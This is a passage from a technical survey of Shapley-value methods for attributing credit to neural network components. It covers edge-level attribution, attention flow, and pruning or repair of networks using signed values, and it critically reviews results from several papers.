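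Attention heads fall naturally into layers, and the groups can be nested further, with layers inside blocks of layers. Keeping each layer's heads together also cuts the computation. For GPT-2 small, Owen values use only coalitions in which at most one layer is partly ablated and the other eleven are each wholly intact or wholly ablated. There are about 100 million such coalitions, compared with 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> for the ordinary Shapley value. At a tenth of a second each, exact Owen values for all 144 heads would take just under four months on one machine, or a few days on a cluster. But the grouping separates heads from their backups, and most of its coalitions lack whole layers, which damages the model more drastically than losing the same number of scattered heads. The widely used SHAP software already computes Owen values for input features.

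Roger Myerson's value, also from 1977, applies to players who can cooperate only if a chain of links connects them. If a coalition splits into unconnected pieces, its payoff is the sum of what the pieces earn separately, and the Myerson value is the Shapley value of the game with these payoffs. Suppose a buyer and a seller can make a deal worth 1 but can only reach each other through a broker. The ordinary Shapley value, computed as if they could deal directly, gives the buyer and seller 1/2 each and the broker 0, while the Myerson value gives all three 1/3.

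Measurements on a network already include this correction. If A feeds B and B feeds C, ablating B cuts C off from A, and the measured payoff of {A, C} reflects that. In the chain of two, A and B are directly linked, so the Myerson value is again 1/2 each. Using the Myerson value would change little in a transformer, because heads in different layers are always linked through the residual stream. Only coalitions whose heads are all in one layer would count as unconnected, and the Myerson value would replace their measured joint effect with the sum of the heads' separate effects.

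### Connections as players

Ablating a component disturbs everything that reads from it. To ablate only the edge from component A to component B, researchers give B a replacement value for A's output, while every other component still receives A's real output. In a transformer, they can do this by changing A's term in the sum that B reads from the residual stream. Treating edges as the players lets researchers tell whether A matters because of what it sends to B or because of what it sends elsewhere.

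A model has many more edges than components. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head sits in an earlier layer than the other. The later head has separate query, key and value inputs, so there are 28,512 edges between heads, not counting those that involve feed-forward blocks. Restoring them one at a time in a single random order would take about 48 minutes at a tenth of a second per evaluation, and a thousand orders would take 33 days.

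The ordinary Shapley value also undervalues the edges on long paths. In the example where A contributes 2 directly and 3 through B, the route through B has three edges (input to A, A to B, B to output) and the direct route has two. All the edges of a route are necessary, so they split its contribution equally. The edge from A to B gets 1, although it carries 3. Dividing B into two consecutive parts without changing what it computes would reduce that edge's share to 3/4.

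*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) removes this dependence on length. It requires that, for every cut separating the graph's inputs from its output, the credit on the edges crossing the cut adds up to the full change in output. An edge that crosses two cuts must get the same credit at both. Together with additivity and a null-player condition for edges, these requirements allow only one division of credit.

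| Edge | Ordinary Shapley value | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|
| input to A | 2 | 5 |
| A to output | 1 | 2 |
| A to B | 1 | 3 |
| B to output | 1 | 3 |

A boundary just after the input crosses one edge, with a credit of 5. A boundary just after A crosses two, with credits of 2 and 3. At every component between the input and the output, the credit coming in equals the credit going out. The total over all edges, 13 here, has no meaning because it counts the same credit more than once.

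To compute these values, the algorithm starts with every component at its baseline value and explores the graph depth-first, taking each component's outgoing edges in random order. Each time it reaches the output, it measures the change in the output and credits that change to every edge on the path it just followed. It then averages each edge's credit over many random orders.

Suppose A sends a signal of 1 to the output both directly and through B, and the output is the product of the two signals. Turning on either route alone leaves the output at 0, because the other signal is still 0. Shapley Flow averages over the two orders in which the routes can be turned on and gives each route 1/2, since whichever is turned on second raises the output from 0 to 1.

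Wang, Wiens and Lundberg designed Shapley Flow for input features with a known causal graph, and tested it on synthetic data and on a model that predicts survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people. For one person in the survival data, a Shapley calculation that treats the features as independent gave age a credit of 0.10. One that follows the causal order gave 0.16, because age also acts through blood pressure. A third calculation, which relied on correlations, gave −0.26, as if age protected people. Shapley Flow recovered both direct and indirect effects without error in the linear tests, but this is only a check of the method, because the order of the edges makes no difference in a linear model.

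The algorithm could in principle run on a network's own graph, and it doesn't need gradients, so the payoff could be accuracy. But a transformer has too many paths for this to be practical. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can either skip the layer or pass through one of its 12 heads. That makes 13<sup>12</sup>, or about 23 trillion, paths, and the algorithm would have to visit all of them for even one random order.

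Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, proposed another method that conserves credit at every node, the recursive Shapley value. Working down from the inputs, it first divides the total change among the edges leaving the source, using the ordinary Shapley formula. At each later node, the players are the outgoing edges, and the payoff of a set of edges is the credit the node would have received if only those edges passed on its new value. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, extend the method to graphs with random noise and prove that it is the only rule satisfying conservation of flow together with flow versions of symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom. They apply it to causal questions, such as how much of an effect on income passes through routes that a court might consider unfair.

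The two methods can assign different credit, even though each comes with a uniqueness proof. Suppose two inputs each rise from 0 to 1, M adds them up, P and Q each copy M's output, and the network returns P²Q, which rises from 0 to 8. The recursive method gives the edges from M to P and from M to Q 4 each, because the output stays at 0 unless both P and Q are active. Shapley Flow gives them 5 and 3, because it adds the inputs one at a time and credits the edges separately for the rise in P and Q from 0 to 1 and the rise from 1 to 2. The methods can disagree because they use different sets of axioms, and each proof shows only that a single rule satisfies its own set.

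Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that both methods trace all credit back to the inputs, although earlier features usually don't fully determine a feature in the middle of the graph. Education, for example, depends only partly on age. They make each edge a player and average over orders of the edges that respect the graph, and they too apply the method to features. Their objection is much weaker for a trained network, where a component's output depends only on the input and the weights. It would apply if the network used random noise, such as dropout, during the run.

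### Edge attribution patching

Researchers who look for circuits in language models mostly estimate edge effects with gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from component u to component v by

(a′<sub>u</sub> − a<sub>u</sub>) · ∂L/∂z<sub>v</sub>

For an edge from component u to component v, a<sub>u</sub> is u's output on the clean prompt, a′<sub>u</sub> is its output on the corrupted prompt, z<sub>v</sub> is v's input, and L is the loss or another measure of the model's answer. Because v's input is a sum that includes u's output, swapping a<sub>u</sub> for a′<sub>u</sub> on this edge alone changes z<sub>v</sub> by exactly a′<sub>u</sub> − a<sub>u</sub>. Multiplying this difference by the gradient of L with respect to z<sub>v</sub> gives a linear estimate of how L would change if the researcher patched only that edge. One backward pass gives the gradient at every component's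 input, so two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt are enough to score all the edges.

EAP approximates one-at-a-time patching, so it shares that method's blindness to backups, and it adds the usual gradient problem that a flat output gives a score near zero. In 2024 Michael Hanna and colleagues proposed a version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, which reduces the second problem. It replaces the single gradient with an average over m points between the two prompts:

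(a′<sub>u</sub> − a<sub>u</sub>) · (1/m) Σ<sub>k</sub> ∂L/∂z<sub>v</sub>, measured at the embeddings x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score multiplies the whole change in u's output by an average gradient, so it is closer to internal influence, rescaled by the size of the change, than to conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change at the same point on the path. The scores need not add up to the change in the answer. For the two neurons y<sub>1</sub> = x and y<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(2x − 1), whose product is the output, the scores are 1/4 and 1/2, and the conductances are 1/4 and 3/4.

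The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, compares methods of finding circuits on a fixed set of models and tasks. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report that EAP-IG, with the benchmark's standard procedure for choosing edges, had the best score on most of them. The benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the highest-scoring edges and plots their faithfulness. CMD is the area between this curve and 1, so 0 is perfect. CPR is the area under the curve, and it is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model.

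| Task | Model | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 0.031 | 2.49 |
| Mary and John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.037 | 2.27 |
| Mary and John | Gemma-2 2B | 0.066 | 5.62 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.185 | 1.06 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.088 | 1.88 |
| Easy science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 0.046 | 1.91 |

The high CPR values come from leaving out edges that push the model away from the right answer, so they are weak evidence of how closely a circuit resembles the model. The signs that separate helpful from harmful edges are also somewhat unstable. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign on the Mary-and-John task.

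The standard procedure for building a circuit starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues replaced it with an optimizer that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The total scores rose considerably, but faithfulness hardly improved. They take this as a sign that the scores still don't closely match the edges' true importance. Some of this mismatch would probably remain even if each edge's separate effect were measured perfectly, because the value of a set of interacting edges is not the sum of their separate effects.

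Published Shapley values for the edges of a language-model circuit are hard to find. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) review methods that patch edges, approximate the patches with gradients, search over subgraphs or infer the wiring from ordinary activations, but they describe none that calculates Shapley values. The closest case discussed here is the three-player game in *Circuit Fingerprints*, where the players are a head's three inputs, each a bundle of edges. Yin and colleagues' own method uses no interventions. It fits a sparse linear regression that predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. On 16 small models with known circuits and on the Mary-and-John task, they report about the same accuracy as EAP and EAP-IG in much less time. The regression finds statistical associations between activations,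 so it can't show on its own that one component depends on another.

### Attention weights and attention flow

Attention weights show how strongly a token attends to each of the others. They add up to 1, as shares of credit would, but Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky proved in 2021 that they can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) summarizes the result. To see the difficulty in a simple game, suppose the payoff of a set of tokens is the total attention they receive when the others are hidden. The model rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, so every non-empty set has a payoff of 1 and all the tokens are interchangeable. With three tokens, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, whatever the original weights were.

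Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also proved that attention flows are Shapley values. Attention flow is computed on a graph whose nodes are the tokens at each layer and whose edge capacities are the attention weights between layers. The attention flow to an input token is the amount that reaches it in a maximum flow from the output token back to the inputs.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that there is often more than one way to achieve the maximum flow, which the earlier proof overlooked. Suppose the output token attends equally to two middle tokens, and each of these has a weight of 0.6 on the first input token and 0.4 on the second. Each middle token receives 0.5 but could pass on up to 1, so it can send between 0.1 and 0.5 to the first input token. That token's total can therefore range from 0.2 to 1, while the total flow stays at 1. They add a penalty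 that keeps the flow through each connection away from its limits. This gives the problem a single solution, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

These results concern input tokens, and the payoff in the game is the amount of flow, not the model's answer. A token can receive a large flow and have no effect on the output if the heads involved copy nothing useful from it. Being a Shapley value also does not by itself show that a score measures a token's effect on the output, because any list of numbers is the Shapley value of some game, such as the one where each coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers.

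## Pruning and repair with signed values

Removing the components with the highest Shapley values shows what a network depends on. Researchers can also use the values to find components that the network could do without or that make it worse, because a marginal contribution can be negative. If the payoff is accuracy, a value of −0.02 means that the component lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on average over the coalitions it could join. If the payoff is something undesirable, such as the loss, the signs flip, so a positive value means that the component makes the network worse.

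Most pruning scores have no sign. The four that Ancona and colleagues compared on the maximum network are never negative, because they measure only the size of a weight, an activity rate or a gradient. Held and Yang point out that removing either a useful or a harmful attention head changes the loss, so both get large gradient scores. Pruning the lowest-scoring heads therefore removes idle heads and keeps harmful ones.

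One-at-a-time ablation also gives each component a signed score, but the sign can differ from that of its Shapley value. Suppose a network's payoff is 0 with A and B both ablated, −0.6 with only A active, 0.5 with only B active and 0.7 with both active. A's Shapley value is the average of −0.6 and 0.2, which is −0.2. But ablating A in the intact network lowers the payoff from 0.7 to 0.5, so its ablation score is +0.2. A negative Shapley value is a reason to try removing a component, but it doesn't guarantee that removal will help.

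### Pruning without retraining

Ancona and colleagues first looked for harmful units in untrained networks with random weights and two hidden layers of 2,048 units each. They computed every unit's Shapley value for the loss on 10,000 labelled training images, then deleted the units with negative values and left the other weights unchanged. Across five random starts, the best pruned networks correctly classified 50.01 per cent of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 23.25 per cent of small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The unpruned networks were right about 10 per cent of the time, which is chance level.

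No weights changed, but choosing among 4,096 units using 10,000 labels is a kind of training, and Ancona and colleagues describe it that way. The experiment still shows that the negative signs carry information, since one would not expect deleting units at random to produce a working classifier.

In trained networks, ranking units by their plain average value over images worked poorly. Many units had large positive values on some images and large negative values on others, so their averages were close to zero and the ranking discarded units that were important for many images. Ancona and colleagues instead ranked units by the mean plus twice the standard deviation of their values across images. The three invented units below show the effect.

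| Unit | Mean value | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps on half the images, harms equally on the rest | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| harms on nearly every image | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The plain average doesn't distinguish the first unit from the second. The adjusted score ranks the harmful unit first for deletion, then the idle one, and protects the unit with mixed effects. This score is no longer a Shapley value, because standard deviations don't add up across images the way the values do. It may work better because the loss has no upper limit, so a few images on which the network is confidently wrong can outweigh many that it classifies correctly, whereas someone who cares about accuracy wants to count all images equally.

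Ancona and colleagues used this ranking to delete filters one at a time from each layer of VGG16, an image classifier, and recorded the average rise in loss over all the deletions. They tested the network on CIFAR-10, where it starts at 93.3 per cent accuracy, and on FMNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

| Ranking | Rise in loss, FMNIST | Rise in loss, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of zeros | 0.30 | 0.56 |
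| Weight norm | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Taylor | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Random order | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Shapley values | 0.11 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, none of the four older scores did meaningfully better than a random order.

Ancona and colleagues' main experiment tested how well a trained network can be pruned with almost no data. They computed the scores from only 100 images, then pruned one layer after another without retraining. They removed 25 or 50 per cent of the units from a CIFAR-10 network, and 20 or 40 per cent from a much larger network that identifies 200 species of bird. The Shapley ranking kept the most accuracy in all four cases, while the second-best method varied. Random deletion came second on CIFAR-10 at the lower rate but did badly on the bird network, where the Taylor score came second. Computing the Shapley scores with five sampled orderings took between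 4 and 22 seconds per layer, because only the layers after the pruned one have to run again. The comparison again left out one-at-a-time ablation.

The advantage shrinks when there is data for fine-tuning (training the pruned network a little further). Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuned networks recover equally well whichever score was used to choose the deletions, even a random one. Ancona and colleagues likewise found that the gap between the scores narrowed as they added data. The remaining weights can evidently relearn what the deleted units did. The choice of score therefore matters most when the original training data is private, or when a network has been adapted to a task with few examples.

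### Repairing a trained network

Ghorbani and Zou used signed values to correct particular faults without retraining. Their gender-classifying SqueezeNet classified only 54.7 per cent of black women's faces correctly on PPB, a benchmark that represents black and white women and men equally. They computed Shapley values with accuracy on PPB as the payoff and ablated the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on black women's faces rose to 81.9 per cent, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Accuracy on photographs like those the network had trained on fell slightly.

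The averages suggest that the repair was more complicated than removing biased filters. If the four groups count equally, the gain of 27.2 points for black women accounts for the entire 6.8-point rise in the average, so the changes for the other three groups must cancel out. Since Ghorbani and Zou also report a substantial gain for white women, accuracy on men's faces must then have fallen. The same pattern would appear if the network had simply become more likely to answer "female", and moving its decision threshold might achieve much of the repair. They also used PPB accuracy both as the payoff and as the measure of success, so some of the gain may be specific to these faces unless they used separate images for scoring and testing.

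The second repair addressed adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it. The attack on Inception-v3 changed each pixel by at most 16/255 of the brightness range and tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. The payoff was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images, so the filters with the highest Shapley values were the ones to remove. Reversing the payoff's sign would give these filters the most negative values instead. The values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the Shapley values for ordinary accuracy.

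Ablating the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. The changed network also classified many of the altered images correctly. But the attack was designed for the intact network, and Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new one that works. Attacks designed on other kinds of network, without access to this one, became 37 per cent less successful on average.

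They tried both repairs with conductance as well.

| | Before repair | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on PPB | 84.9% | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | – | 16 | 20 |
| Clean accuracy after stopping the attack | 74% | 67% | 53.2% |

Conductance produced a smaller gain on PPB than the Shapley ranking and needed many more deletions, 105 in all. This may be partly because conductance, unlike the Shapley calculation, can't use accuracy or the attack's success rate directly as the payoff.

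### Attention heads that interfere between languages

A language model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as it learns more languages. Researchers usually blame a lack of capacity and add parameters. Held and Yang proposed that attention heads specialised in one language may instead add noise when the model processes another, in which case removing those heads should help.

They trained XLM-R further on English examples only, for the sentence-pair task described earlier and for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For each language, they computed the heads' Shapley values and removed every head whose confidence interval lay entirely below zero. They then measured accuracy on separate test data. Each language needs only 144 yes-or-no settings, one for each head.

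On the sentence-pair task, removing between four and nine heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average. The gain was largest in Chinese, at 3.78 points, and smallest in Swahili, at 0.37. Removing the same number of heads at random lowered accuracy in every language except Swahili. Removing the heads with the smallest gradient scores raised accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, but did as well as the Shapley ranking in Hindi and Chinese.

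Tagging gave more uneven results. In seven of the 13 languages, no head was reliably negative, so Held and Yang removed none. The table shows the accuracy for the other six languages, in per cent.

| Language | Heads removed | Intact model | Shapley values | Random heads | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Greek | 4 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
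| French | 2 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| Hindi | 2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 62.6 | 55.3 | 48.9 |

Accuracy rose by 12.4 points on Chinese and by an average of 1.6 points on the other five languages. Removing 18 heads at random also raised Chinese accuracy by 5.1 points, about two-fifths of that gain, which suggests that much of the English-trained model interferes with tagging Chinese. Pruning by the gradient score slightly lowered Chinese accuracy, as expected if that score mostly finds heads that have little effect.

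The fifth head in the sixth layer had a positive value for Swahili and strongly negative values for the other 14 languages. In one example from Held and Yang, it links the endings of two Swahili verb forms that both mean "I live". They suspect that it handles an infrequent Swahili pattern and adds noise elsewhere. The head may also explain why, on the sentence-pair task, pruning every language with the English values worked about as well as using each language's own. For tagging, the English values were no use for pruning, because no head had a negative value in English.

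Held and Yang also deleted heads one at a time in order of value, continuing far past the negative ones. Accuracy stayed above that of the intact model for the first six deletions. With 44 per cent of the model left, their ranking was 12.2 points ahead of the gradient score, but averaged over all stages it was only 0.6 points ahead. It also beat values from sampling without truncation by 1.6 points on average. The bias from truncation may help with pruning, or the estimates without truncation may have been noisier.

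Computing the Shapley values took several days on one graphics card, about 100 times as much computation as the gradient scores. Scoring each head by ablating it alone would need only 145 evaluations and would also give signed scores, but neither this study nor Ghorbani and Zou's repair experiments include a comparison with that method.

### Why the gains need not add up

Held and Yang removed all the negative heads at once and accuracy rose, but the Shapley formula doesn't guarantee this. In the three-component game, the network needs C and at least one of A and B. Suppose A and B each also add noise that lowers the score by 0.2 whenever they are intact. By additivity, the noise lowers each one's Shapley value from 1/6 to about −0.033, yet removing both because their values are negative would make the network fail.

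| Components intact | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| C | 0 |

Removing either component A or component B alone improves the network, and both have negative Shapley values, but removing both destroys it. A's value is an average over coalitions with and without B. Once B is removed, only the coalitions without B matter, and in those C needs A.

Harsanyi dividends show why summing Shapley values can mispredict the effect of removing a group of components. Removal loses the entire dividend of every set that contains at least one member of the group, but the sum counts only the members' share of each dividend. Here A and B each have a dividend of −0.2 alone and 1 together with C, and all three together have a dividend of −1. Removing A and B loses −0.4 + 2 − 1 = 0.6. Their Shapley values include half of each pair's dividend and two-thirds of the triple's,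 so they add up to −0.4 + 1 − 0.67 = −0.07, which wrongly suggests that removing both would give a small gain.

Two components can also each cause the same fault, so that removing one leaves the fault in place and only removing both repairs the network. Testing deletions one at a time would miss this repair. Errors from judging components separately occur in real language models too. For Mishra's groups of 100 neurons, the neurons' separate effects suggested that removing the group would help, but it usually did harm.

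It is therefore safer to remove one component at a time and recompute the values after each removal. In the example, removing A raises B's value in the remaining game from −0.033 to 0.3, so pruning would stop there. Each recomputation requires a full new estimate. A precaution that takes less computation is to keep the original order, measure performance after each deletion, and stop when it falls.

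### Predicting the scores of layer subsets

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of removing whole layers from Llama-2-7B, a language model with 32 layers. Layers 27 and 10 did the least harm when removed individually, but removing both gave a slightly higher perplexity (15.4535) than removing layers 10 and 11 (15.4279). Perplexity rises with the model's average loss per token, so lower is better. The difference grows as more layers are removed.

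Their method evaluates combinations of layers with little compute by training a second, very small network, the surrogate, to predict the language model's score. They first ran the model on ten short passages from books with 8,000 random subsets of its layers, split equally among subsets of 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18 layers. For each subset, they recorded the intact model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's. The surrogate takes 32 zeros and ones that mark which layers are present, has one hidden layer of 64 units, and learns to predict this ratio. They then used it to estimate how much each layer adds, averaged over 80,000 random subsets, and deleted the layers with the lowest averages.

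Running the subsets took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, training the surrogate took less than one, and estimating the values took another 15. Without the surrogate, Ding and colleagues give a time of 320 hours in their text and about 160 in a table. At the speed of their first stage, it would take closer to 80 hours, so the surrogate still saves a lot of time.

These averages aren't quite Shapley values, which give every coalition size equal weight. The surrogate explains about 94 per cent of the variation in scores for new subsets of the sizes it trained on, but only 25 per cent when most of the test subsets keep 12 to 16 layers. Ding and colleagues therefore use only subsets that keep at least 18 layers. As with Held and Yang's truncation, the results describe layers in a mostly intact model, which is what pruning requires. Training on subsets drawn without fixed sizes gave much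 worse pruned models.

The table compares their method with two others on encyclopedia text. SLEB deletes one layer at a time and rescores the rest after each deletion, while ShortGPT deletes the layers whose output most resembles their input.

| Layers removed from Llama-2-7B | Surrogate | SLEB | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 36.4 |
| 9 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 82.0 |
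| 12 | 38.1 | 58.1 | 158.0 |

The surrogate's advantage over SLEB is small until a third of the layers are gone, which suggests that rescoring the layers after each deletion captures much of their interaction. The result in the last row also depends on the settings. With other numbers of training subsets between 3,000 and 15,000, the perplexity after removing 12 layers ranged from 43.9 to 54.6, and with 100 passages instead of ten it was 61.9, worse than SLEB's. On the larger Llama-3-8B, the surrogate method did much worse than SLEB on this text after 12 deletions, though better on two other collections. For Llama-2-7B, it was never more than about 1.5 points ahead of the next best method on a set of nine question and language tests.

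The surrogate predicts the score of any combination of layers, but the last step reduces these predictions to one number per layer and deletes the layers with the lowest numbers, so the problem with A and B can return. There are about 226 million ways to remove 12 of 32 layers, and the surrogate is small enough to evaluate them all. A researcher could skip the Shapley values and search for the best combination directly. She would have to check the top combinations on the real model, because such a search tends to favor those whose scores the surrogate overestimates.

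### Payoffs that don't measure performance

A negative value means harm only if the payoff measures performance. Two recent methods use other payoffs, and their scores need a different reading.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scores heads by the entropy of their attention choices, approximated from single heads and pairs as described earlier. The choices are the positions each head attends to most, recorded on 500 maths problems. Removing the 20 per cent of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity on such problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 after random deletions, and made the model run 22 per cent faster. Random deletion sometimes did better at deletion rates up to about 12 per cent, and the experiment did not test any other way of ranking heads.

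According to the accompanying theory, removing low-value heads leaves the rest close to an equilibrium, where no head could gain much by changing on its own. A gain here is a reduction in "free energy", which the method computes from the entropies, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model's answers. At most, it shows that the deleted heads added little variety to the record of attended positions. A head that always attends to the previous token adds almost no variety, but it may be essential.

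This game also can't identify harmful heads. Adding a head to a group can't lower the group's joint entropy, so every marginal contribution is zero or positive, and so is every exact Shapley value.

Bouchaffra's calculation also contains a sign error. By definition, a pair's dividend is its joint entropy minus the two separate entropies, which is never positive. Bouchaffra reverses the sign for pairs but not for single heads, and reports positive dividends for every pair. The example of three identical heads above used the correct sign, which ranks them last. With his formula, each scores 2H instead of 0, so the published ranking favours duplicates and tends to discard heads that behave independently.

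The sample is also too small to estimate the required entropies. With 500 problems, no estimated entropy can exceed ln 500 ≈ 6.215. Nearly all the pair dividends in BERT's first layer equal 6.215, which the formula gives when each head's record is different for every problem, whether or not the heads are related. These uniform values more likely reflect the sample size than the high redundancy Bouchaffra infers from them.

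In *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) prune Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have an adjustable curve on each connection and nodes that add up their inputs. Pruning can make such a network easier to interpret as well as faster, because a researcher can sometimes read the whole network as a formula if few nodes remain. The usual method keeps a node if the curves attached to it have large enough values. But these values depend on the range of the inputs, so the same node can look important on one set of data and useless on another.

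Fan and colleagues treat the nodes of one layer as the players and the network's average output as the payoff. They trained networks with five hidden nodes on four known formulas, using inputs between −1 and 1, and scored the nodes on that range and on each half of it. Over 50 runs, the Shapley ranking stayed much the same across the three ranges, while the usual ranking changed a good deal. They then removed equal numbers of nodes by each ranking and retrained the networks. Those pruned by Shapley value still had lower test error, perhaps because such small networks have too little spare capacity for retraining to remove the difference.

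When the payoff is the average output, a node with a negative value lowers the output, which may be necessary to compute the formula correctly. A value of zero is ambiguous too. One of Fan and colleagues' formulas multiplies two inputs, and its average over the full, symmetric range is zero, so the values of the nodes must add up to nearly zero however much the network relies on them. One of their pruning rules compares absolute values, which at least keeps strongly negative nodes. The loss would be a safer payoff, but it requires correct answers for the data, and they chose the output partly so that the method also works without those answers.

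### Protecting valuable filters

High Shapley values are useful in continual learning, where a network must learn a series of tasks without forgetting the early ones. Training on a new task normally overwrites weights that the old tasks need, so Vahedifar and colleagues freeze the highest-ranked filters of their ResNet-18 after each task and keep training the rest. With ten planned tasks, they can freeze a tenth of the filters for each, so the network never grows and they don't need to store old images.

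In the harder version of Vahedifar and colleagues' ImageNet test, the network has to choose among all the classes it has met, without being told which task an image belongs to. Its accuracy was 41.3 per cent after ten tasks, 34.2 per cent after 20 and 25.6 per cent after 50, each about a point higher than that of DyTox, a method that keeps 20,000 old images. Compared with the next best method that stores nothing, they report gains of 2.88 per cent in this version and 6.46 per cent in the easier one, where the network knows the task.

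Freezing a filter's weights doesn't fully preserve what it does, because its input comes from earlier filters, and the unfrozen ones keep changing as the network learns. Running only the old task's filters on that task avoids this problem, but then the chosen tenth must work alone, and duplicates among the top-ranked filters would waste part of it.

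## Why a high value does not identify a mechanism

An engineer who wants to delete, protect or freeze components only needs to know which ones matter. A mechanistic claim describes how the network reaches its answer, for example that one head finds the right name and another copies it to the output. Even when Shapley values are exact, the top-ranked components may not be the parts of such a mechanism.

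### Three games with the same values

Suppose that in each of three networks, two components, A and B, reach a payoff of 1 together.

| Network | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values | Loss from ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose a model scores 0 without components A and B, a with either one alone, and 1 with both. Each component adds a when it comes first and 1 − a when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/2 for any a. Different mechanisms can therefore give the same values. If both components are needed (a = 0), A might find a name that B then copies. If either suffices (a = 1), both might copy the same name. If each adds half (a = 1/2), they might supply separate pieces of evidence for the name.

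A game with n components has 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 payoffs, not counting the empty coalition, and the Shapley formula reduces them to n values. For ten heads, it reduces 1,023 payoffs to ten values, so the payoffs can change in 1,013 independent ways without changing any value.

Reporting the Harsanyi dividend of each pair of components recovers some of the information that Shapley values lose. The dividend of A and B is 1 if both are needed, −1 if either suffices and 0 if each adds half. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger sets can interact in ways that pairwise dividends don't measure.

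### The top-ranked set and the best circuit

Finding a circuit means choosing which components to keep, and the deletion tests showed that a good ranking for deletion can be a poor guide to that choice. Suppose that A and B are interchangeable, so that together or alone they contribute 0.6, and that C independently adds 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. Keeping the top two, A and B, gives a faithfulness of 0.71 (0.6/0.85), while keeping A and C gives a faithfulness of 1.

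She can avoid the mistake by adding one component to the circuit at a time and measuring again after each. Once A is in, B adds nothing and C adds 0.25. But this search fails when two components work only together, because neither adds anything on its own.

### How much a component matters and what it computes

The payoff table contains no information about what a component reads or writes. For an attention head, Zhang and colleagues separate the two using the head's weights. Multiplying its query and key matrices gives the "QK unit", which determines which tokens the head attends to. Multiplying its value and output matrices gives the "OV unit", which determines what it writes to the residual stream. Describing what the head does requires both units, and its Shapley value doesn't provide either.

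A component can also have a high value because every task needs it. Suppose each of a network's ten tasks needs its own specialist component and a general component N, which keeps the residual stream at a workable scale. On each task, N and that task's specialist get 1/2 each, so someone who studied only one task would give them equal parts in the explanation. Averaged over all ten tasks, N still gets 1/2 but each specialist gets 1/20, so comparing several payoffs reveals the difference. The early blocks that received 29 per cent of the credit in Llama 3 8B on question answering may well be partly general in this way.

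When searching for class-specific filters, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the filters that matter most overall. This removes general components, but also any filter that is important in general and has a special role in the class being studied.

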